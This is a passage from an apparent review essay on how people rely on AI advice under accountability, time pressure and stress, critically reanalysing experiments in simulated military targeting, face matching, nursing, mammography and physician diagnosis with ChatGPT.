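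Compared with participants who had received only general information, those who had been warned about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had been told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants.

The result may reflect the difference between accountability and responsibility, which Wilkins describes as an obligation. A manager can tell a recruiter that the decision is hers without asking her about it later. If she expects no questions, the statement gives her little more to lose from a mistake. A warning that the system makes errors raises her estimate of P(AI wrong), which makes each check more worthwhile under the effort account.

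Skitka's training experiment fits this explanation. Students who were told that they must check the aid still followed most of its wrong instructions, while those who also learned about the mistakes people make with such aids followed fewer. In both experiments, information about errors helped more than telling participants their duty. Neither experiment made participants defend their choices to anyone, so neither is evidence against accountability.

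Who hears the explanation may also matter. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock of accountability between people. It found that accountability helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know their audience. At work, people usually know who will question them. If the nurse knows that the senior doctor trusts the software, having to explain her decision at the morning handover gives her a reason to agree with the software.

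### Two seconds to compare two faces

Passport officers compare a traveller with a photograph, often with help from facial recognition software, and may have to process each passenger within 40 to 70 seconds. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then gave an initial answer, saw the decision of a simulated recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer.

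The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure. Its six errors were on pairs that had been relatively hard for real recognition software to classify. Each participant saw two of these pairs at each viewing time. The first-answer figures in the table are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
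| First answer right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answer changed after seeing the verdict | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

People with two seconds changed their answers more often than people with ten, and the system's advice improved their accuracy more. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but also note that hurried people had more wrong answers to change. Participants changed 48 answers for every 100 that were wrong at first under the two-second limit and 46 under the ten-second limit, so most of the increase in switching could have happened without people becoming more willing to defer.

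Time pressure did not significantly increase how often people accepted the system's errors (p = 0.29), but the result is inconclusive because each person saw only two such errors at each viewing time. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 44% when people had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size, which would matter a great deal at a border.

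Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. On pairs that the system got wrong, they switched 33% of the time when their first answer had been a guess, but only 7% of the time when they had been "definitely" sure. Their confidence was similar across the three viewing times, although they were less accurate with two seconds. People may not fully notice how much a short look has damaged their judgement.

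Participants in this experiment could not check the advice against the photographs, because the photographs disappeared before the advice was shown. They could only decide how far to trust their memory. A passport officer who gets an unexpected result can look at the traveller again, though time pressure might discourage this. Hua and colleagues cite a study of medical X-rays in which people with an automated aid searched the images less when they had less time.

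An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an easier set of faces, showed the same general pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant despite a large sample. They suspect that people did too well on their own to gain much from the system.

### A countdown that people could ignore

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used a task in which participants could check the AI's advice. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and participants had to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

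Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole shift and a 60-second countdown for each alien. The countdown turned red at zero but never forced an answer. Participants without clocks had shifts of the same length, so the clocks added a feeling of urgency without reducing the time available.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with a clock and without one. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others answered alone before seeing it. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when that answer was inferior or wrong.

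| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, advice first | 51% | 56% |
| Overreliance, own answer first | 37% | 42% |
| Time per alien, advice first | 48 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Time per alien, own answer first | 65 seconds | 56 seconds |

The increase in overreliance among people who saw the advice first could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). But alternating between tasks with and without clocks weakened the comparison, because people kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared. People at work might also keep hurrying after a rushed hour, even once the queue has cleared.

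Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who each worked for 20 minutes with or without clocks. This time, the clocks significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). With the clocks running, these people also overrelied more than those who answered alone first, but they worked faster, and their accuracy was not significantly different.

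Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gave the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. This approach may suit tasks in which all mistakes are about equally serious. For the triage nurse, an approach that saves time could still be worse if it leads her to accept more "safe to wait" scores for people having heart attacks.

One proposed explanation for the effect of time pressure is that an AI recommendation works as an anchor. People start from the suggested answer and adjust it as they think, and hurried people stop adjusting sooner. If so, answering before seeing the advice should protect people from time pressure. Hua's participants answered first and showed no significant rise in accepted errors, which fits this idea. But participants in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment also answered first, and a time limit still made many of them worse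 at resisting wrong advice, so answering first does not protect people completely.

Some people were also consistently more likely than others to accept poor advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, how much people overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted how much they would in the last ten, with or without a clock. A hospital that gave everyone more time would still have some reviewers who accepted too many of the AI's recommendations.

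### Stress

A countdown may make people hurry without frightening them. McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, induced stress directly with the Trier Social Stress Test, which usually involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. They also offered some participants money. All participants then tried to learn a pattern over many rounds, with advice from two AI partners that alternated every ten rounds. One partner was more reliable than the other.

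Money affected how people relied on the more reliable partner, and stress had a weaker effect. Neither had much effect on how they used the less reliable one. People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to follow it. Those who were both stressed and motivated by money made the slowest decisions.

McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that people thought more deliberately before going against good advice. Hesitation could also explain the slowness, as it may have in Johnson's bone-disease experiment, so we can't tell from decision times whether stress improved error detection.

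Advice may also reduce stress. Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that advice from an AI was associated with less stress and less felt responsibility in ethically hard choices. A frightened reviewer might find that relief attractive. It also complicates research on stress. Relying heavily on the AI may make people calmer, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that calm people are more inclined to rely on AI.

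Measuring physical signs of stress, such as cortisol or heart rate, before the advice appears would help to separate the two effects. Swaroop's and Hua's experiments were online and recorded answers, timing or confidence, but no physical signs. They can show that a shorter viewing time or a visible clock changed people's decisions, but not whether stress was the reason.

### Method or result

Time limits have the most consistent effect of the three pressures, and it is mostly unhelpful. None of the experiments found that a time limit made people better at resisting wrong advice. Time limits made them worse at this in Swaroop's second experiment and for most of Haduong and Smith's participants. Shaw and Nave found no noticeable change, and Hua's result was unclear. The effect on overall reliance is less predictable: Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure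 increased or reduced reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

Of accountability, time limits and stress, only accountability has reduced errors in several experiments, but it is less reliable than those results suggest. The clearest benefits came from simulations with students, and making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. There is too little evidence on stress to say whether it helps or harms error detection.

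It also remains unclear whether people should be held accountable for their results or for how they reached them, because none of these experiments compared the two. In the 2000 flight simulation, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for results, either overall performance or accuracy. The pilots who did better felt accountable for both their performance and how they used the automation, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

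Holding people accountable for their results is likely to affect them differently from holding them accountable for how they decide. If a nurse answers only for what happens to her patients, she can skip a check whenever the software's recommendation is probably right, and she will usually face no consequences. If she has to explain how she reached each decision, she can't use a lucky result to excuse a skipped check. But she could satisfy a careless supervisor by ticking a box to say she had checked.

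Asking the nurse afterwards may not reveal what she did, even if she is honest. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. A record of which readings the nurse opened before accepting the score would be better evidence than her memory, though it would not show whether she understood them.

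## Simulated military targeting decisions

Armed forces use software that recommends targets, reportedly including in Gaza and Iran. Researchers have simulated decisions based on such recommendations, with students, cadets, military personnel and members of the public as participants. One team concluded that people trust AI far too much when deciding whether to kill. Another found that military personnel trust it less than they trust human intelligence officers. The experiments measured different things and gave participants very different views of the target, so these conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

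### Giving up right answers on random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 558 people play the operator of an armed drone, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded them all that their mistakes could make children suffer and die. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They gave an answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard whether a robot agreed, and answered again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile.

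The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that its advice was random. It agreed with them in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
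| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against first answer in firing or holding fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Average confidence before the advice was about 55 in the laboratory and 56 online. It rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that people were right. When the robot disagreed, people who kept their answer lost 9 points of confidence in the laboratory and 8 online. Among those who changed their answer to match the robot's, confidence stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose from 50 to 54 online, so many of them authorised or called off a strike while unsure of their answer.

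The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people changed their answers no more often with a life-sized humanoid than with a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. The results may therefore apply to ordinary software as well as to talking robots.

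Listening to this robot was bound to lower accuracy, because it disagreed at random and participants were right more often than not. In the laboratory, the robot was wrong in about 72% of disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues do not report how often people gave way when they had been right or wrong, but those rates can be calculated from the other figures if first answers were about as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in the rest. On that assumption, people in the laboratory gave way about 72% of the time when they had been wrong and about 53% of the time when they had been right, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

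For the online experiment, the same calculation gives 62% and 30%. Their sum of 92% would mean that people changed right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite with their statistical model. Because the published percentages and the model conflict, the online results are a poor guide to error detection.

Participants may have been more reasonable than the word "overtrust" suggests. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Nobody told participants after a round whether they had been right, so their only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory participants in about 4 rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in 6, a difference few people would notice. Holbrook and colleagues reply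 that participants could have been suspicious of a robot that said it could be wrong and then contradicted them half of the time.

Everyone received the reminder about children, so there was no low-stakes group for comparison. The experiments show that people will defer heavily to bad advice even when they imagine that a mistake would kill, but not whether the thought of killing made them defer more or less than they would have in a harmless memory game.

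### Willingness to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, seems to contradict this. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, from the University of Haifa, describes the plan for participants to assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

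Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that this is a single study with clear limitations.

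This design compares sources, so it suits the study of algorithm aversion better than the study of error detection. The study's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), and Shereshevsky's summary both describe how willing people were to approve strikes, but neither mentions a correct answer to any scenario. Without a correct answer, refusing a strike might mean either that the participant had spotted a bad target or that they had let a dangerous one go.

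People can distrust software more than they distrust officers and still accept far too many of its errors. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed strikes are on the wrong house, and that reviewers can't tell which. If they approve 80 strikes when officers propose them and 70 when software does, an experimenter will find algorithm aversion. But about 35 of the 70 software-proposed strikes they approved will be on the wrong house.

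By contrast, Holbrook and colleagues' experiments had right answers to compare with, but no human adviser. Participants might have changed just as many answers for a human partner, or more, which would mean they gave way too easily to anyone who disagreed. Both teams could therefore be correct, because people may follow AI advice about killing too readily and follow human advice even more readily.

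### When more civilians would die

Unlike most experiments on AI advice, *Black Box Warfare* used scenarios that differed in how much harm a wrong decision would do, in this case to civilians. The paper interprets the wider gap in the worst cases as a sign that people become more averse to algorithms when more is at stake.

The gap could also widen because people want more certainty when a strike endangers more civilians, even if their trust in the software doesn't change. Suppose a reviewer believes that intelligence officers are right about 90% of their targets and that the software is right about 80%. For a strike that endangers few civilians, he wants to be 70% sure, so he approves recommendations from both. For one that endangers many, he wants to be 85% sure, so he approves only the officers' recommendations.

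A participant might also refuse a strike on a target he believes is genuine. International humanitarian law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If he applied that rule, he would approve fewer of the damaging strikes, whether officers or software recommended them. This would create a gap in approval between officers and software only if he also doubted the software's estimate of the damage or of the target's value.

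More information could close the gap by letting reviewers judge a target for themselves, which makes it less important who supplied the details. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But equal approval rates don't prove that judgement improved, because the extra detail could have made people readier to approve the software's good and bad targets alike, as persuasive explanations can.

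In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot also had more success persuading participants to hold fire than to strike. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds, and less likely to reverse their decision about the missile, than people who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

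The threshold account predicts this pattern if killing civilians seems worse than letting enemies escape. Targeting software such as the replica in *Black Box Warfare* recommends strikes, so reluctance to kill looks like distrust of the software. A study that uses only recommendations to strike can't show whether people reject them because they dislike algorithms or because they don't want to kill on evidence that seems weak.

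### Software and human analysts on the same task

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point looked at images of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds per round, and the harder images hid some of these features. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

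The comparison group came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

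Both groups changed their answers slightly more often after advice from the AI than after advice from the human analyst, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that people generally distrust algorithms in military decisions. However, participants only identified aircraft and were not asked to approve an attack with a stated number of civilian victims.

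Cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds in which they received advice, and the public in 23%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated to how reliable the advice was.

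In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The result shows that cadets paid attention to a claim about reliability. Doing so would be a good habit if their army described its software accurately, but dangerous if it did not.

### Counting who followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors on the easier images, where participants had enough information to check the AI's answer. The public changed to a wrong answer in 9.0% of rounds with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

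The paper also reports that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. About half of the advice was correct, so the figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly all of the correct advice.

The way Kahn and colleagues counted rounds probably explains this. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds, about 45% of them (1,580) with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592 rounds. It must therefore include nearly every easier round with AI advice, and the AI would have agreed with the participant in many of those. A participant who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The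 cadets' counts are similarly close, with about 519 rounds expected and 516 analysed.

This problem affects the finding about wrong advice less. If both the participant and the AI were wrong, the participant had no right answer to give up. The civilians were worse at the task, so they were probably in that position more often. That would have given them fewer chances than the cadets to be misled, but they still followed wrong advice more often. The cadets' real advantage in resisting bad advice may therefore be larger than the published figures.

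Military training may not explain why cadets stood by their first answers more often than civilians did. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. People who can hardly do a task have little reason to stand by their first answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but a score from five practice rounds is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment would not have removed all of skill's influence.

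The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians, and they knew more about AI. They also took part three years later, when people had much more experience of AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a good reason to think the gap didn't affect skill at the task, but a weaker reason to think it didn't affect willingness to follow an algorithm, which Horowitz and Kahn had themselves linked to familiarity with AI. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, and none was yet an officer with experience of approving strikes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

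### What people could see for themselves

AI seemed to make no difference in a simulation with 81 Australian trainee officers. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed them video clips of about 20 seconds, seen through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. A stranger approached or passed a friendly soldier and produced a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. Participants had to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent and hold fire otherwise. A third of the clips had correct labels of the kind object-recognition software produces, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none.

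| Labels | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but only 54 people saw the clear clips and 27 the blurred ones. By a rough calculation, the difference between correct and wrong labels is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way for clear video and 12 for blurred video. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect, and in battle even a small one would lead to deaths. Participants often thought the labels had affected them. In the blurred clips, they said wrong labels had harmed their decision 45% of the time.

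Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that participants ignored the AI's labels because the briefing had warned them about errors and because people prefer to rely on what they see themselves. Many participants also reported that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake, which was sensible because the labels were wrong half the time.

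Holbrook and colleagues' robot was no more informative than these labels and also came with a warning, yet people gave way to it in most disagreements. The clearest difference between the studies is what participants could check. The Australians watched the stranger and the object for many seconds and could notice the software's mistakes. The drone operators had to rely on their memory of a symbol from a rapid sequence, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

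In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 or 67, while those who changed it had started at 49 or 50. Hua and colleagues' participants, who matched faces from memory, also switched more often when they were unsure. Uncertainty about what they had seen is therefore the best-supported explanation for why some people deferred and others did not.

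In one of the Australian clips, a figure in military clothing held an unusually shaped camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' statistical model estimates that participants made the right decision only 32% of the time in this clip, compared with 94% when the figure held a rifle, so most of them shot someone who was carrying a camera. In the blurred version, the share of right decisions fell to 20%. Participants were usually confident whether they were right or wrong. Correct labels made no detectable difference, so people seem to have disregarded software that could have stopped them from killing an unarmed person.

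The researchers describe their participants as hesitant to shoot. They report that in the clear clips, participants were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired. Those figures are inconsistent with the camera result, but they would make sense if they instead measure how often a decision to hold fire, or to shoot, was right. On that reading, participants rarely spared an attacker and often shot a harmless person.

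### Speed, training and the meaning of the stakes

The experiments can't settle the dispute between "overtrust" and "aversion" by majority vote, because each one lacked a comparison that another had.

| Experiment | People | Right answers to compare with | Human adviser to compare with | Different levels of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 | Yes | No | No |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 | None reported | Yes | Yes |
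| Kahn and colleagues | 938 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 | Yes | No | No |

Time pressure on the decision does not explain why people deferred to the robot, because participants saw the images only briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer. If an officer gets only a brief look at the evidence, more time to decide will not improve that look. Participants in the Australian study had 20 seconds, and some complained that the clips dragged. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that people in more of a hurry would have relied on the labels more. The West Point experiment did have time limits, but the shorter limit came with harder images, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of image difficulty.

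Military training could explain why cadets, trainee officers and Israeli personnel showed some resistance to AI while Holbrook's university and online participants showed little, but the military participants also did different tasks. The cadets and Australian trainee officers could usually see what they were judging. The Israeli study compared the software with human officers, whom military personnel may trust more than civilians would. If West Point cadets did the drone task, which relied on imperfect memory of symbols, they might defer to the robot as often as Holbrook's participants did.

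The emphasis on harm differed too. Holbrook's participants were explicitly reminded about dead children and deferred heavily to the AI, while the Australian participants felt no urgency and ignored it. For now, the difference in what people could see explains this contrast at least as well, so the studies don't establish that grave consequences cause deference. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend testing this by telling future participants more about the fatal results of a mistake, to see whether they rely on the AI or use it to share the blame.

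Of the four projects, only *Black Box Warfare* compared different levels of harm. Its reviewers were more reluctant to act on the software's recommendations when the danger to civilians was greater. That reluctance would save lives if they held back mainly on mistaken targets. If they held back equally on mistaken and genuine ones, they had become more cautious but no better at finding the software's errors.

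## Experiments with medical and criminal justice cases

Most of the cadets, students and online workers in the military simulations had never made a decision that could kill someone. Researchers have also tested some nurses, doctors and judges, who make grave decisions for a living, on realistic cases with right and wrong advice. These experiments test the effect of expertise better than the effect of severity, because nearly all of them use only serious cases. If radiologists see only images that might show cancer, for example, researchers cannot compare their behaviour with how they act when little is at stake.

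### Patients who may be getting worse

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review 10 past intensive-care cases each. Participants saw every patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations that pointed out relevant data, or both.

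In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey and colleagues report that participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Good performance meant showing high concern for emergencies and low concern for stable patients.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because people can become more worried about stable patients than about emergencies. Suppose that without AI they rate their worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline reverses it, with stable patients rated 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

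Participants could see the data that contradicted a wrong prediction. When they worked alone, they easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong, but they misjudged those cases after seeing its predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people resist wrong advice when they can check it, although that idea fits the experiments on bonuses. Checking may need to produce something close to proof. Arithmetic proves that the ball costs 5 shillings, but a slowly rising heart rate can be interpreted in more than one way, and a confident prediction can lead people to the wrong interpretation.

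The annotations made little difference when a prediction was also on the screen. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed the annotations. This could be because the bar was vivid or because it showed the AI's conclusion. Showing the same percentage in small grey type would help to separate these explanations.

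Morey and colleagues argue that participants failed to recognise wrong predictions, and weren't saving effort or consciously leaving the decision to the AI. If so, frightening a nurse into trying harder might not help her much. But it is hard to tell from a rating whether she studied the chart and was persuaded or barely looked at it.

The study allows one comparison by severity, between emergencies and stable patients. Misleading predictions led people to mistake emergencies for stable cases and stable cases for emergencies, so the risk of neglecting a dying patient did not stop them from accepting false reassurance. Under the threshold account, people should still accept false reassurance less readily than a false alarm. The percentages above can't show whether they did, because they combine both kinds of patient.

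Average performance could make such software look safe. At the midpoint of each range, the best predictions improved performance by 60% and the worst reduced it by 108%. If every prediction belonged to one of those two groups, average performance would still improve as long as fewer than about 36% were among the worst. A hospital that saw only the average might buy the software without learning that its worst predictions leave nurses unable to tell which patients are in danger.

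### Experience in reading mammograms

Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether expertise protects people. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

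| Radiologists | Rated correctly with right suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

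The differences overstate the harm from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the most experienced group would have rated 65% of the images correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and right suggestions raised it by the other 17.

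*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a later eye-tracking study that did include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Readers made more errors of omission with AI on the cancers that it missed, and the median share they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for a shorter time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This finding fits the effort account better than Morey and colleagues' explanation does. A reader who expects the AI to flag a cancer has less to gain from searching an image it hasn't flagged. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers were professionals who knew what a missed cancer can do to a patient.

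*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong AI output more often in other medical tasks. It also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely and wrong advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones.

People's tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent in both cases. The West Point cadets likewise changed their answers about as often on an analyst's advice as on an algorithm's. A hospital that replaced its software with a second doctor would therefore still need reviewers who could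 spot that doctor's mistakes.

### Doctors and flawed advice from a language model

Unlike a radiologist, who judges what they see, a doctor making a diagnosis has to combine symptoms, test results and medical knowledge into an explanation. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of how doctors in Pakistan would handle wrong explanations from ChatGPT. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating language models. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or conventional sources.

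For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should have been able to identify. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

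Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the diagnoses each doctor had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
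|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, and three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the whole loss came from the cases with flawed recommendations, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. Some participants never consulted the flawed advice, so the effect on doctors who read it would be larger.

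Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the loss may have come from doctors not receiving helpful advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have done nothing or may have prevented a much larger loss.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4 added. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, which would be underreliance, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

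Doctors would avoid both problems if they could tell which recommendations needed checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, tested cues meant to help them do this. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

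The result fits the effort account, since the cues showed where an error was likely. The patients in both groups were equally sick, so the cues helped without any change in severity. But some physicians may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. To distinguish better checking from deference to the light, researchers would have to include cases where the light was green and the recommendation was wrong.

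### Triage without a right answer

The nurse in the running example works in emergency triage, which is harder to study because experts often disagree about whom to treat first. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of problem to 263 people with no medical or triage training. Participants read about two casualties and chose between them. They then saw the choice an artificial decision-maker had made in a similar scenario and rated how much they trusted it.

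People trusted the decision-maker more when it made the same choice they did. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation was weak, though, at 0.15 among participants recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations worked best when people already agreed with the AI. Their statistical model gives no support for this. Compared with having an explanation available behind a button, having none multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when person and AI disagreed. When they agreed, the figure was about 0.90:

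$$0.64 \times 1.41 \approx 0.90$$

A figure closer to 1 means a smaller effect, so explanations seemed to matter less when people agreed with the AI. None of these effects was statistically significant.

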